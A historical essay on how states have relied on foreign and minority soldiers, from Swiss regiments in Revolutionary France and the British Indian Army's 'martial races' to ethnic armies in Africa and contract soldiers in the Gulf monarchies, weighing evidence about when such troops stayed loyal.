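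Most of the money came from Castile. Bankers preferred to lend against taxes that its parliament or the Church had approved, because those taxes brought in more and were easier to predict, so Philip had a financial reason to seek consent. But the bankers also accepted silver from the Americas as security, and he needed no taxpayer's consent for that, just as Gulf rulers later needed none for oil revenue. The bankers had more power over him than most taxpayers did, and they used it to protect their loans.

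The Libyans had no assembly that could offer Carthage money in return for lower taxes or milder rule. Their money gave them influence only when they handed it to the rebels, and Carthage punished them after it won the war. The villagers around Zichem could not bargain either, since the soldiers came to their doors and took what the king had failed to send.

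## Swiss and French troops in the French Revolution

Unlike Philip II's unpaid mercenaries, the Swiss soldiers who served the kings of France had governments at home that bargained for them. Switzerland was then a loose league of small self-governing states called cantons. Depreter, in *From Private Entrepreneurship to State Monopoly*, describes a treaty of 1521 that let the French king recruit between 6,000 and 16,000 men there. In return he paid a regular subsidy, however many men he raised, and the cantons could recall their soldiers. France and the cantons last renewed the treaty in 1777. Such contracts were common. Wilson, in *Subsidy treaties and troop contracts*, writes that foreign powers hired several million Europeans between the early sixteenth century and the mid-nineteenth.

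### Soldiers with a second master

More detailed contracts, known as capitulations, set the terms on which each regiment served. Swiss officers tried their own men under Swiss law, and Protestants could generally keep their religion in a Catholic kingdom. According to Swissinfo, a handful of families controlled recruitment and made profits of up to 18 per cent. The families needed a licence from the canton and employed former officers, many of them innkeepers, to sign men up.

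The cantons supplied troops in return for more than the subsidy. According to University of Oxford's *A profitable partnership*, France also sold them salt, which Switzerland could hardly produce for itself, gave Swiss merchants trading privileges, and paid pensions to leading Catholic families. These benefits gave the king leverage over the cantons. In 1715 Louis XIV excluded the Protestant cantons from a new treaty because Bern, the strongest of them, would not return land won from the Catholics.

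Machiavelli had warned that borrowed troops obey somebody else. For the French king, the danger was that the Swiss cantons might call their men home, not that they would try to take his throne. In early 1792 revolutionaries from Marseille disarmed a Bernese regiment at Aix, and Bern recalled it.

### July 1789

In the first years of the Revolution, French and foreign troops faced the same unrest under the same king, Louis XVI. The French Guards were an elite infantry regiment of about 3,600 men who garrisoned Paris. In June 1789 some of them refused to act against crowds, and Parisians broke into a prison to free guardsmen their colonel had locked up. Louis gathered more troops around the capital. About half were Swiss or German, because his government thought foreigners were more reliable against rioters.

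On 12 July a German cavalry regiment charged a crowd near the Tuileries Palace, and some French Guards fired on the cavalry. Two days later 61 French Guards brought cannon and helped a crowd of up to 1,000 attack the Bastille, a royal fortress and prison. Its garrison was made up of 82 army pensioners and 32 Swiss soldiers from the Salis-Samade regiment. The garrison killed more than 90 attackers and lost one man in the fighting, but the pensioners pressed the governor to surrender, and he gave up after about four hours. Most of the French Guards went over to the Revolution and became the professional core of the National Guard, a new citizen militia.

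The 32 Swiss soldiers at the Bastille are weak evidence that the Swiss were more loyal than the French. Several other Swiss regiments were camped nearby, but the baron de Besenval, the Swiss officer who commanded the troops around Paris, doubted that his soldiers would fight and withdrew them without ordering them to retake the city. Louis still trusted the Swiss, and in early September he hastily renewed his alliance with the Catholic cantons.

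### The mutiny at Nancy, August 1790

Besenval warned in 1787 that Swiss troops' pay had to keep up with food prices, or even devoted captains might sell their posts to feed their families. The worst trouble came from the ranks, at Nancy in eastern France, where the garrison consisted of two French regiments and the Swiss regiment of Châteauvieux.

In 1790, soldiers in the three regiments at Nancy believed that their officers were keeping money that belonged to them. The French infantry forced its officers to pay. When two soldiers from the Swiss regiment of Châteauvieux asked to see their regiment's accounts, their officers had them flogged. French soldiers took up the two men's cause, and all three regiments eventually mutinied. The dispute had begun as wage bargaining of the kind the Army of Flanders had practised, but the elected National Assembly feared that discipline was collapsing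 throughout the army and authorised force. On 31 August General Bouillé fought his way into the town with troops that included other Swiss regiments.

A Swiss military court then had one of the men of Châteauvieux broken on the wheel and more than twenty others hanged, and sent 41 to the galleys. The French mutineers, who came under French law, suffered nothing comparable. By the spring of 1792 public opinion had turned. The legislature freed the galley prisoners, and Paris held a festival for them.

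Nancy is the closest thing to a fair test in these years, because French and Swiss soldiers there had similar complaints at the same time. Both groups mutinied. The men of the Swiss regiment of Châteauvieux faced an exceptionally large loss if a revolt failed (L in the loyalty condition), but they still mutinied once they thought their officers were cheating them. However, their quarrel was with their officers, and nobody had ordered them to fire on a crowd. Other Swiss soldiers obeyed an order to attack the mutineers.

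### The Tuileries, 10 August 1792

By the summer of 1792 France was at war with Austria and Prussia, and many Parisians suspected the king of hoping for an enemy victory. The legislature had dissolved his new Constitutional Guard in May. It also wanted the Swiss Guards, his household infantry, out of the city, but the minister of war refused to send them away. In early August Parisians learned that the enemy commander had threatened the city with vengeance if anyone harmed the royal family. The Center for History and New Media's *The Attack on the Tuileries (10 August 1792)* records that on 4 August the most radical district of Paris threatened an uprising if the legislature did not act by midnight on the 9th.

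New World Encyclopedia's *Insurrection of August 10, 1792* puts the attackers at 20,000 and the royal forces at 1,200. About 900 of the defenders were Swiss. The figure of 1,200 must leave out most of the National Guards posted at the palace, who are usually estimated at about 2,000. Another 300 Swiss Guards had left for Normandy a few days earlier to escort grain.

The defence began to collapse before any fighting. During the night insurgents took over the city government, then summoned and arrested the marquis de Mandat, who commanded the National Guard and had planned the defence. He was dead by morning. When Louis reviewed the National Guards at the palace, some of them jeered. Many, including gunners, left or joined the insurgents, although men from the wealthy Filles-Saint-Thomas district stayed with the king. Louis then took his family to the legislature, which met nearby, and left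 the Swiss to defend the palace.

The insurgents entered the courtyard and urged the Swiss to change sides, but the Swiss refused. Shooting broke out, and each side later blamed the other for starting it. The Swiss cleared the courtyard with disciplined volleys, but the attackers regrouped and came back in greater numbers. When Louis heard the firing, he ordered the Swiss in writing to lay down their arms and return to barracks. Obeying in the middle of a battle meant almost certain death, so their officers held the order back until men were falling fast and ammunition was low. The Swiss then retreated through the palace gardens, where the crowd broke them into small groups and killed them. About sixty who had surrendered died in front of the city hall.

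Estimates of the Swiss dead vary widely. The University of Oxford gives a figure of more than 500. Their commander, Louis-Auguste d'Affry, who had been ill that day, reported in November that about 300 had died at the palace. By a higher estimate, only about 300 of the 900 survived the battle, and some 200 of those died of wounds or in the prison massacres of September. The attackers lost between 200 and 400 men. On 20 August the legislature effectively dismissed all the Swiss regiments in French service by ending their privileges. A month later its successor abolished the monarchy.

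Paine's argument is that a hated foreign guard will fight because it cannot survive the ruler's fall. This fits what happened to the men in the gardens but is less true of the survivors. Up to 350 of them later enlisted in the revolutionary army, while others joined the royalist revolt in western France.

### How much the comparison proves

Louis's Swiss Guards fought for him and most of his French Guards deserted him, but nationality was only one of the differences between them. Many French Guards had wives in Paris and worked at a trade there when off duty. The Swiss Guards had barracks outside the city, and many of them spoke German. Governments that could not afford barracks lodged soldiers with civilians, which brought the two into contact (Childs 2011). The Swiss were also better paid. Their officers often came from the same cantons as their men, whereas the colonel of the French Guards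 was a newcomer whose strict discipline had made him unpopular. Louis might have kept more of his French soldiers if he had housed them outside Paris, paid them well and given them officers they respected.

The dates differ too. The French Guards deserted in 1789, when a soldier could join the crowd and still believe that he served the king. The Swiss fought in 1792, against people who wanted to remove the king.

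The Swiss Guards were also too few to save the king. The National Guards who walked away outnumbered all the Swiss in the palace. Under the old treaty the cantons had to supply the king with no more than 16,000 men for all his wars, so he could not have policed France with Swiss soldiers alone. Napoleon Bonaparte, then a young officer, watched the attack and later thought that Louis would have won if he had appeared on horseback. It is hard to know whether he was right, but the king did order his most loyal soldiers to stop fighting while they still held the palace.

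### Why European states turned to citizen armies

The revolutionaries wanted an army of citizens, but too few volunteered, so the government turned to conscription. In 1793, when France faced defeat, it proclaimed the levée en masse, which in theory put the whole population at the disposal of the war effort, as Caiani writes in *Levée en Masse*. Over the next eighty years the other great powers largely stopped hiring foreigners for their home armies. Three political scientists give different reasons for this change.

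| Author | Why states changed | What this explains well | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barry Posen | Large armies of motivated citizens won wars, so rivals copied them | Why imitation followed French victories | France's early victories also had other causes |
| Janice Thomson | Governments feared that citizens who fought abroad would drag them into wars, so they restricted foreign service and the supply of mercenaries shrank | Early neutrality policy in the United States | France and Prussia stopped recruiting foreigners before they restricted their own citizens |
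| Deborah Avant | Defeat discredited the old army, and reformers prevailed where the ruling elite was divided | Why France, Prussia and Britain changed at different times | It rests on three countries, and an elite's divisions are easier to see afterwards |

Posen ties the mass army to nationalism. *War and Nationalism* (2015) quotes his argument that the first such army depended on a revolution whose ideology stressed the equality of all Frenchmen. On this view, a king could not copy French methods without changing his subjects' loyalties.

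In *From Mercenary to Citizen Armies*, Avant doubts that citizen soldiers explain the French victories. In 1806 France beat Prussia at Jena and Auerstedt on the same day, although the Prussians had almost twice as many men at Auerstedt. She blames the Prussian defeat on poor generals, a divided command and a king who refused to use spies. Prussia could have responded with better leaders and a small professional army that still took foreigners. Prussian captains had preferred foreigners, sending native conscripts home on leave and keeping the hired men under arms.

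Prussia's defeat gave reformers their chance. The military aristocracy was already split, and the king appointed officers who believed in citizen soldiers to the commission that investigated the defeat. In 1813 Prussia ended foreign recruitment and made military service universal. Britain had done well against Napoleon with many foreigners in its ranks, and it tried to hire more for the Crimean War of the 1850s. It changed this policy only around 1870, after performing poorly in the Crimea and seeing Prussia win major victories.

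Avant's account is the best of the three on timing. Her case against Posen is weaker, because a single battle does not test the advantage of having more men. A state that could conscript its population could replace an army it had lost, and railways later made it possible to move and supply millions of men. Rulers can also copy a winning army even if they are wrong about why it won.

The order of events is a problem for Thomson's argument. Switzerland, one of the main suppliers of foreign troops, did not outlaw foreign service until 1848, long after Prussia had stopped recruiting abroad. Moral disapproval does not explain the change well either. *Challenging the Strength of the Anti-Mercenary Norm* (2018) finds that policymakers were broadly indifferent to mercenaries during the Napoleonic and Crimean wars. The change was also incomplete. France's restored monarchy hired Swiss regiments again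 in 1816. They fought for Charles X in the revolution of 1830 and were dismissed when he was overthrown, but the new government founded the Foreign Legion the following year.

Rulers had good reason to hesitate before arming their subjects. Prussian conservatives objected that citizen soldiers would expect a say in government, and reformers argued that men with a duty to serve should have a right to take part in politics. The king accepted military reforms while he needed them to fight Napoleon. Once the danger had passed, he resisted constitutional reforms, and the war minister who had made the new military system permanent resigned in 1819. Avant (2012) argues in *War, Recruitment Systems, and Democracy* that citizen armies supported democratic practices where such armies became established. In Prussia, subjects had to serve from 1813 but had no elected national parliament until the revolution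 of 1848.

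## The British Indian Army and the "martial races"

While European states were replacing foreign soldiers with citizens, Britain was ruling India mainly with Indian troops. In early 1857 the East India Company, a trading company that had become a government, employed about 232,000 of them, alongside some 45,500 Europeans. That year most of the Bengal Army, the largest of the Company's three armies, rebelled or had to be disarmed. The British rebuilt it with men from a few communities, mostly in the Punjab and Nepal, and had to keep those communities content.

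### The rebellion of 1857

The Bengal Army enlisted few Bengalis. Most of its infantrymen, or sepoys, were high-caste Hindus from Oudh and Bihar, farther up the Ganges, and many joined through a relative or neighbour who was already serving. *The Bengal Army and the outbreak of the Indian Mutiny* (David, 2001) reports that such men made up nearly four-fifths of a battalion raised in 1814–15 and about 65 per cent of the Bengal infantry in 1851. British officers liked tall recruits from respectable families, and expected a soldier to vouch for anyone he brought in. But recruiting through serving soldiers also filled the regiments with kinsmen. Henry Lawrence, an artillery officer turned administrator, warned in 1844 that the greatest threat to British rule came from its own troops.

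Oudh was still an independent kingdom then, and a soldier from there could petition the British representative at its court through his commanding officer. Sitaram Pandy's father let him enlist in 1812 because he hoped a son in the army would help him win a lawsuit over a mango grove. The Company ended this privilege when it annexed Oudh in 1856. The annexation also made thousands of foreign recruits and their families subjects of the Company.

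The soldiers had other complaints. They had lost an allowance for serving in the Punjab when it became British territory in 1849, promotion depended on seniority, and from 1856 every new recruit had to agree to serve overseas. Then a rumour spread that the cartridges for a new rifle were greased with cow and pig fat, which offended both Hindus and Muslims. On 10 May 1857 the Indian regiments at Meerut mutinied and marched to Delhi, where they proclaimed the elderly Mughal king their ruler.

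Most historians since 1900 have treated the defence of religion as the main cause of the 1857 mutiny. David argues that professional grievances mattered more and that the cartridges gave the soldiers an issue they could unite around. His argument helps explain why the armies of Madras and Bombay, which also contained Hindus and Muslims, mostly stayed loyal. But soldiers could resent their pay and also believe that the British meant to convert them, so evidence for one motive does little to rule out the other.

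Many of the mutineers wanted a new employer. Indian soldiers had traditionally been free to switch rulers, but by 1857 the Company had defeated or absorbed most of its competitors. At Lucknow the mutineers' officers agreed to crown a young king of Oudh on condition that the army choose his chief minister and the soldiers receive double pay. Few of them tried to rule in their own names, much like the Turkish commanders at Samarra. David suggests that they needed princes whom ordinary people would follow.

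He estimates that about 36,800 men of the regular Bengal infantry mutinied. The British disarmed or disbanded another 23,800, many of whom might otherwise have mutinied too, and only about 5,700 stayed loyal. By contrast, he counts about 12,700 loyal men and only three disloyal officers in the Punjab Irregular Force, a frontier force of Sikhs, Punjabi Muslims, Pathans and Hindus. Almost all the men in the Gurkha battalions, which recruited in Nepal and the neighbouring hills, also stayed loyal, and one battalion fought throughout the siege of Delhi. The British raised many more regiments in the Punjab during the war, and Nepal's prime minister brought several thousand troops to help them retake Lucknow.

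The Punjabis had little reason to protect the Bengal sepoys, who had helped the British conquer the Punjab less than ten years before. That conquest had also put about 100,000 soldiers of the old Sikh army out of work. But origin did not always predict loyalty. Most of a Sikh regiment mutinied at Benares, as did some Gurkhas guarding a treasury at Kasauli. In the regular infantry, the British disbanded most of the 34th Regiment for mutinous conduct, although almost 7 per cent of its men were Sikhs. Sikhs made up less than 1 per cent of the regiments that stayed wholly or partly loyal. A few outsiders evidently did not guarantee a regiment's loyalty, but the figures are too sparse to show whether the outsiders made any difference.

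### An army divided against itself

In 1858 the British Crown took over the government of India, and a royal commission under Jonathan Peel, the war secretary, considered how to organise the army. It reported in March 1859 that India needed about 80,000 European troops. In cavalry and infantry, it recommended no more than two Indian soldiers for each European in Bengal, and no more than three in Madras and Bombay. The ratio in Bengal had been 5.6 to one before the rebellion. It also recommended that Europeans man most of the artillery.

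The government broadly followed this advice. In 1865 a minister told Parliament that the government had cut the Indian army from 265,000 men to 114,000 (Hansard). It abolished the regular Indian artillery, leaving Indians only a few light batteries, mostly for the mountains. It also stationed a European regiment with every two Indian ones, so that every major base had British troops. In 1914 there were still only about two Indian soldiers for each European. In the loyalty condition, these measures lowered p, the chance that a revolt would succeed, whatever the soldiers thought of their employer.

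Officials disagreed about how to keep the Indian soldiers divided. The commission wanted each regiment to mix men of different castes and regions. Charles Wood, who ran Indian affairs in London from 1859, wanted the regiments to differ from one another. He wrote that if one mutinied, he would like the next to be "so alien that it would be ready to fire into it". In 1862 the government compromised by letting different regiments use different systems. In some, men of every background served in the same company, while in others each company or the whole regiment came from a single community.

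Over the next twenty years, officers of the fully mixed regiments reported that their men had lived together for so long that they no longer cared much about their differences. The government feared that such men could mutiny together, and in 1883 it abolished the mixed system in Bengal. After that, each company, and in some cases each regiment, recruited from one community.

India had no general mutiny between 1858 and 1947. David counts 20 smaller ones, half of them during the two world wars, and most resembled strikes over pay or conditions. The worst before the Second World War was at Singapore in 1915, when half of an Indian battalion rose and 34 people died. David attributes the absence of a general mutiny partly to better officers, promotion on merit and higher pay. Higher pay cannot explain much of it among ordinary infantrymen, who earned seven rupees a month until 1895 while the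 price of their food rose. The stronger British garrison may have mattered more, but the government made so many changes at once that nobody can separate their effects.

### Who counted as martial

By the end of the nineteenth century the British justified their choice of recruits with the doctrine of "martial races", which held that some Indian communities were naturally suited to war and others were not. 1914-1918-online's *The Concept of "Martial Races"* lists Sikhs, Punjabi Muslims, Gurkhas, Pathans and Garhwalis among these races. The Punjab and the north-west frontier supplied 28 per cent of the recruits for the Indian infantry in 1862 and 57 per cent in 1914, while Madras's share fell from 40 per cent to 11. Frederick Roberts, the commander-in-chief from 1885 to 1893, particularly favoured Sikhs and Gurkhas. 1914-1918-online's *Military Planning and Wartime Recruitment (India)* describes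 how the army disbanded many southern regiments between the 1880s and the 1900s and replaced them with men from the favoured groups.

*Changes in the Communal Composition of the Indian Army*, a table published by the Indian jurist B. R. Ambedkar, shows how the army's composition changed after 1914. It puts the north-west's share in 1914 at 47 per cent, lower than the other source does, probably because the two sources count different parts of the army.

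| Origin of the troops | 1914 (%) | 1919 (%) | 1930 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punjab, north-west frontier and Kashmir | 47 | 46 | 58.5 |
| Of these, Sikhs | 19.2 | 15.4 | 13.6 |
| Of these, Punjabi Muslims | 11.1 | 12.4 | 22.6 |
| Nepal, Kumaon and Garhwal | 15 | 14.9 | 22 |
| Of these, Gurkhas | 13.1 | 12.2 | 16.4 |
| Upper India | 22 | 25.5 | 11 |
| South India | 16 | 12 | 5.5 |

In 1930, about four in five soldiers came from the north-west or the Himalayan hills. The Punjab had less than a tenth of India's population.

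British officers had some military reasons for these preferences. They expected the next major war to be against Russia, on the cold Afghan frontier, and thought northerners would cope better there. But the list of martial races also changed with the army's needs. Before the rebellion of 1857, officers had considered the high-caste men of Oudh the best soldiers in India. Afterwards, they found martial qualities in the communities that had helped put the rebellion down. When the army ran short of men in 1917, it began to accept groups it had not previously considered martial, but it dropped many of them after the war. By 1930, according to Ambedkar's table, it had no Brahmins.

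### Amritsar, April 1919

The British used Indian soldiers to control crowds as well as to fight on the frontier. In April 1919 protests against new security laws turned violent in the Punjabi city of Amritsar, and mobs killed five Europeans. Brigadier-General Reginald Dyer took command and banned public meetings. Several thousand people still gathered on 13 April in the Jallianwala Bagh, an open space almost entirely enclosed by walls and houses. Some had come for a political meeting, and others were visiting the city for a festival.

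Dyer arrived with fifty riflemen and placed Gurkhas to the left of the entrance and Baluchis to the right, according to Open, an Indian magazine. He gave no warning, and within about thirty seconds he ordered his men to fire. They fired 1,650 rounds in about ten minutes. He stopped when he judged that they had only enough ammunition left to defend themselves on the way back, according to an extract from Collett's biography, *The Butcher of Amritsar*. He made no arrangements for the wounded. The official inquiry counted 379 dead, but the Indian National Congress, the main nationalist party, put the number much higher.

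No soldier is known to have refused to fire. Open's *Jallianwala Bagh* reports that two Gurkhas supposedly said afterwards that the shooting had been "splendid" while it lasted, but this is weak evidence of what fifty men felt. The army made Dyer give up his command, but nobody prosecuted him or the men who had obeyed him.

Amritsar is in Punjab, the province that supplied more soldiers than any other, but Dyer had brought riflemen with few ties to the city. The Gurkhas among them came from Nepal, an independent kingdom, so they resembled the foreign troops that some independent states have used against their own citizens.

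### Peshawar, April 1930

Eleven years later in Peshawar, the capital of the north-west frontier, some soldiers from a "martial race" refused to act against a crowd that was just as foreign to them. The soldiers of the 2nd Battalion of the 18th Royal Garhwal Rifles were Hindus from the Himalayan district of Garhwal, hundreds of miles away, while most of the crowd were Muslim Pathans.

On 23 April 1930 the government arrested several nationalist leaders in Peshawar, and a crowd gathered to protest. Many of the protesters supported the Khudai Khidmatgars, or "Servants of God", a movement pledged to non-violence. Armoured cars drove into the crowd, a British dispatch rider was killed, and troops opened fire. The first press reports gave the death toll as twelve. The official toll later rose to about 30, and nationalists claimed several hundred.

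Indian nationalists remember the Garhwalis for refusing to fire that day after one of their sergeants, Chandra Singh, told them not to. But the court-martial tried 17 men for refusing duty on 24 April, when their officers wanted to send them back into the city. Taranaki Daily News' *Troops Disobey Orders* (1930) reported evidence that several had declined to kill children and old people. Others complained about pay, pensions or rations. *The Peshawar Mutiny* (2015), a chapter of military history, says that two platoons were involved, they used no violence, and the army treated them with unusual harshness because of the wider unrest.

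The court sentenced one man to transportation for life, another to fifteen years in prison, and the remaining fifteen to between three and ten years, according to Evening Star's *Orders Refused* (1930). The government withdrew its troops from the city and did not fully regain control until 4 May. The two platoons' refusal made commanders doubt their other troops, even though the platoons could not have held Peshawar against the rest of the garrison.

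The circumstances of the two orders may explain the difference better than the soldiers' origins. At Amritsar a general stood beside his men and told them to fire almost as soon as they arrived, so they had no time to talk. The Garhwalis had seen what happened on the first day and had a night to discuss it before they were due to go back. They had also served in Peshawar long enough to be tired of the work. They came from elsewhere and had no relatives in the crowd, but they were not indifferent to killing unarmed people. Two incidents are too few to establish how often foreign troops obey such orders, and at Peshawar other soldiers did fire.

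### What the Punjab received in return

Once the army depended on the Punjab, the government had to avoid angering the province's farmers. *The Garrison State* (Tan 2005) describes how military needs came to shape the Punjab's administration, politics and economy. The government built huge irrigation canals in the west of the province and gave plots of newly watered land to veterans, and to settlers who bred horses or camels for the army. A law of 1900 made it harder to sell farmland to anyone outside a list of "agricultural tribes". It protected indebted farmers, including many soldiers' families, from losing their land to moneylenders.

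The farmers' influence was clearest in 1907. The provincial government had raised water charges and passed a bill that tightened its control over settlers on the canal lands. Farmers protested, and agitators appealed to Sikh soldiers. The commander-in-chief, Lord Kitchener, worried about the effect on the army, and the viceroy vetoed the bill. Constitutional reforms in 1919 let former soldiers vote even if they did not meet the property qualification. From the 1920s a party of rural landowners that cooperated with the British dominated the Punjab's politics.

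The British therefore still had to bargain, but with the minority they recruited. The benefits went mainly to landowners and military families, while moneylenders and townspeople in the same province lost out. But in the last years of the First World War, officials also gave villages quotas of recruits and sometimes used force to fill them.

In a review, Ahmed (2007) notes Tan's argument that Pakistan inherited the "garrison state" of the western Punjab, which it received in 1947. Ahmed also writes that the British at first kept Punjabis, especially Sikhs, out of the army because they feared them, and changed this policy only in 1857. David's evidence suggests a more gradual change, since the Company had raised Sikh regiments from 1846 and opened its regular infantry to Punjabis in 1850.

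### The Indian National Army and the naval mutiny

The British Indian Army could not maintain its system of selective recruitment during the Second World War. It grew from about 200,000 men to more than two million, and the favoured communities could not supply them all. Many of the new soldiers had grown up during the campaign for independence.

When Singapore fell in February 1942, the Japanese captured tens of thousands of Indian soldiers. By the end of August, according to a figure cited by Ghosh, about 40,000 prisoners had pledged to join an Indian National Army (INA) that would fight the British. The nationalist leader Subhas Chandra Bose took charge of the INA in 1943. These men had sworn loyalty to Britain, but its defeat had made its power look less permanent, and their captors offered them better treatment and a patriotic cause.

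In November 1945 the British put three INA officers on trial at the Red Fort in Delhi. One was a Muslim, one a Hindu and one a Sikh, so Indians of all three religions could identify with them. The commander-in-chief, Claude Auchinleck, had reported a few days earlier that most of the army considered the INA men traitors, as Basu recounts in *How the British Raj ultimately fell to INA trials* (2017). Protests followed across the country, and Congress lawyers defended the accused. The court convicted all three and sentenced them to transportation for life, but in January 1946 Auchinleck cancelled the transportation and only dismissed them from the army.

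On 18 February sailors of the Royal Indian Navy in Bombay went on strike over bad food and racial abuse. The mutiny spread to dozens of ships and to bases in other ports. Indian History Collective lists the sailors' political demands, which included the release of INA prisoners and the withdrawal of Indian troops from Indonesia, where they were helping the Dutch regain their colony. Air force men struck in sympathy, and workers in Bombay rioted. Leaders of Congress and the Muslim League urged the sailors to give up, and they surrendered on 23 February.

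The best-known evidence that these events drove the British out is weak, because it rests on one man's memory of a conversation twenty years earlier. In a 1976 letter, the retired judge P. V. Chuckraborty wrote that Clement Attlee, the prime minister who granted independence, had told him in 1956 that the main reason was the declining loyalty of Indian forces. DailyO's *How Gandhi, Patel and Nehru colluded with Brits to suppress Naval Mutiny* (2015) quotes the letter in support of a partisan argument. The Asian Age column *INA and Independence* offers firmer evidence by describing official files on the army's reliability and a plan, Operation Gondola, to move British civilians in remote areas to guarded camps. The plan shows that officials took the danger seriously, though governments often plan for disasters they do not expect.

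Britain had other reasons to leave. In 1942 it had already offered India self-government after the war, it was nearly bankrupt, and the Labour government elected in 1945 favoured independence. On 19 February 1946, the day after the naval mutiny began, ministers announced that they would send a mission to negotiate a new constitution, so they must have planned the mission before the mutiny. In *The Indian Army and the End of the Raj*, Marston stresses that the army survived as an institution through independence and partition, despite efforts to undermine it. The trials and the mutiny did not cause Britain's decision to leave, but they probably hastened its departure by making it too risky to stay by force.

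### Minority soldiers in French Syria

France followed a similar policy in Syria and Lebanon, which it governed under a League of Nations mandate after the First World War. Its local force, the Troupes Spéciales du Levant, drew heavily on minorities such as Alawites, Druze and Circassians. Sunni Arabs, the largest group in Syria and the mainstay of Arab nationalism, were under-represented. Many Circassian and Kurdish recruits were also Sunnis, so the French seem to have been more wary of Arab nationalists than of a particular religion.

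At first almost all the officers were French. By 1945 about 90 per cent of the officers in the 14,000-strong force were Arabs, although France kept control of it, according to *Special Forces of the Levant*. When France bombarded Damascus in May 1945 to hold on to its position, many of the soldiers deserted. As in India in 1857, men who had served reliably for years became less reliable when their employer's rule was in doubt.

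Syria inherited the force at independence, and Alawites later used the army to gain power. Hafez al-Assad, an Alawite air force officer, took control in 1970, and his family ruled until 2024. French recruitment gave Alawites an early foothold in the army, and poverty also led many to enlist, because the army offered poor young men a free education and a career. Several coups and purges in the 1960s also removed rival officers, so French recruitment did not by itself make Alawite rule inevitable.

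### Ethnic armies and coups in Africa

Colonial powers in Africa also favoured particular communities in recruiting soldiers, and many new presidents inherited officers from groups other than their own. Some presidents tried to fill the army with men from their own ethnic group. Kristen Harkness argues in *The Ethnic Army and the State* (2016) that these attempts help explain why coups became so common. Officers from other groups could expect to lose their posts, so they had reason to act against the president while they still commanded troops, as the commanders under al-Mutawakkil and Turanshah had acted against their rulers.

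Harkness found that coup attempts were four times as likely where early leaders built armies on ethnic lines, according to a summary by the Africa Center for Strategic Studies. She identifies a second danger when an election brings in a president from a different ethnic group, because soldiers who owe their jobs to the old president may fear that the new one will replace them. *Statistical Tests* (2018), a chapter of her later book, uses data from archives in Africa, Europe and the United States, and focuses on leaders who built ethnic armies when their officer corps was already diverse.

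The fourfold difference may overstate the effect, since a president who already feared a coup had more reason to recruit his own people. Uganda shows how hard it is to separate the effect of ethnic recruitment from other causes of coups. Idi Amin, who seized power in 1971, massacred soldiers from the Acholi and Langi, on whom his predecessor had relied. He replaced them with his own Kakua, with Nubians and with rebels from southern Sudan. He then faced at least seven coup attempts, but he had made many enemies besides the officers he purged. A Tanzanian invasion finally overthrew him in 1979. Kenya's first president, Jomo Kenyatta, was more cautious. He left the regular army in place at first and built up an air force and paramilitary units from his own Kikuyu to balance it. He died in office in 1978.

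## Foreign soldiers in the Gulf monarchies

African presidents who distrusted the armies they inherited usually looked for loyal soldiers among their own citizens, but the rulers of the six Gulf monarchies (Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, or UAE) have had the money to hire soldiers abroad. Most of these recruits are legionnaires, who wear the uniform of the state that pays them. In 2011 some of them helped put down a mass uprising in Bahrain. Foreign recruits have not taken power for themselves in any of the six states.

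### Who serves, and in what numbers

No Gulf government publishes figures for its foreign soldiers. Barany's *Foreign Contract Soldiers in the Gulf* (2020) draws on more than 150 interviews he held between 2011 and 2019 with officers, politicians, academics and security experts. Many of its numbers have no named source, so they are best treated as rough estimates.

| Country | Main origins | Barany's figures | How firm they are |
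|---|---|---|---|
| Bahrain | Pakistan (many of them Baluch), Jordan, Yemen, Syria | 64% of National Security Agency staff in 2009; about 10,000 Pakistanis in all the security forces | The first figure matches a leaked list; the second has no named source |
| Kuwait | Bangladesh, Saudi Arabia, stateless residents | 25–50% of the regular forces in 2016 | Weak: some experts put the rank and file nearer 80% |
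| Qatar | Pakistan, Sudan, Somalia, Colombia | Up to 85%, leaving out officers and conscripts | An upper limit |
| UAE | Oman, Yemen, Colombia | At least 70% of enlisted men come from Oman and Yemen | A single estimate |
| Saudi Arabia | Pakistan, Yemen, Sudan | A smaller share than its neighbours | No overall figure |
| Oman | Mostly its own citizens, some of Baluch descent | The fewest foreigners of the six | No figure, but a clear policy since the 1980s |

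Foreigners mostly fill the lowest ranks, especially in the army. A smaller number are sergeants, often Jordanians, whom Gulf commanders value for their training. Officers are nearly always citizens. Many of the foreigners do not fight. Kuwait has a brigade of Bangladeshis for support work, and other Bangladeshis put up tents and carried water for Emirati troops in Yemen. A high share of foreigners therefore does not prove that a ruler depends on them for his safety.

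### A shortage of soldiers or distrust of subjects

Rulers in Qatar, the UAE and Kuwait hire foreign soldiers largely because few citizens want the work. Davidson's *Expatriates and the Gulf Monarchies* put Qatar's citizens at only 290,000 in about 2013, and foreigners at roughly nine-tenths of the UAE's residents. Young Qataris can usually find better jobs than guard duty. In poorer Oman, citizens regard military service as well paid and prestigious, and they do almost every job in the armed forces. Kuwait and Saudi Arabia also admit only citizens to their National Guards. That these rulers reserve such important forces for citizens suggests that distrust of citizens is not the main reason for hiring foreigners.

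Bahrain needs a different explanation, because its government turns away subjects who might serve. The ruling Al Khalifa family is Sunni and most citizens are Shia. *The Bahrain Defence Force* (Barany 2016) describes the army as virtually closed to Shia because the monarchy considers them potentially disloyal. The police, however, have employed some Shia, according to a press report reposted by Global Policy Forum.

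A ruler who hires foreign soldiers only to fill vacancies still gains politically. Barany points out that these soldiers seldom have political aims, and that the ruler can dismiss them or lose them in battle without a public outcry.

### How Bahrain built its security forces

In March 2009 the opposition-aligned Bahrain Center for Human Rights announced that it had obtained a list of the more than 1,000 employees of the National Security Agency, Bahrain's intelligence service. By its count, 64 per cent were foreigners, mostly from Asia, and no more than 4 per cent were Shia citizens, who worked as informants or in junior posts. The Center (2009) put the Shia share of Bahrain's citizens at about two-thirds, while the Carnegie Endowment (2019) put it at 55 to 60 per cent.

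The Bahrain Center for Human Rights was campaigning against the agency, but the government's reaction suggests that the list may have been real. The Center's *Targeting the President of the BCHR in the same case* (2009) says that the authorities were holding a Bahraini reportedly accused of leaking information about the agency. Barany gives the same 64 per cent, probably from the same list, so his article does not independently confirm the figure. The figure also covers only one small agency.

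The Center's larger claim, that Bahrain had more than 20,000 special forces, 90 per cent of them foreign, is much weaker. Cordesman and Al-Rodhan (2006), in *The Gulf Military Forces in an Era of Asymmetric Wars*, counted 10,600 men in all the internal security forces and 11,200 in the military. Barany's 10,000 Pakistanis would have been almost half of that combined total, though the forces grew after 2011.

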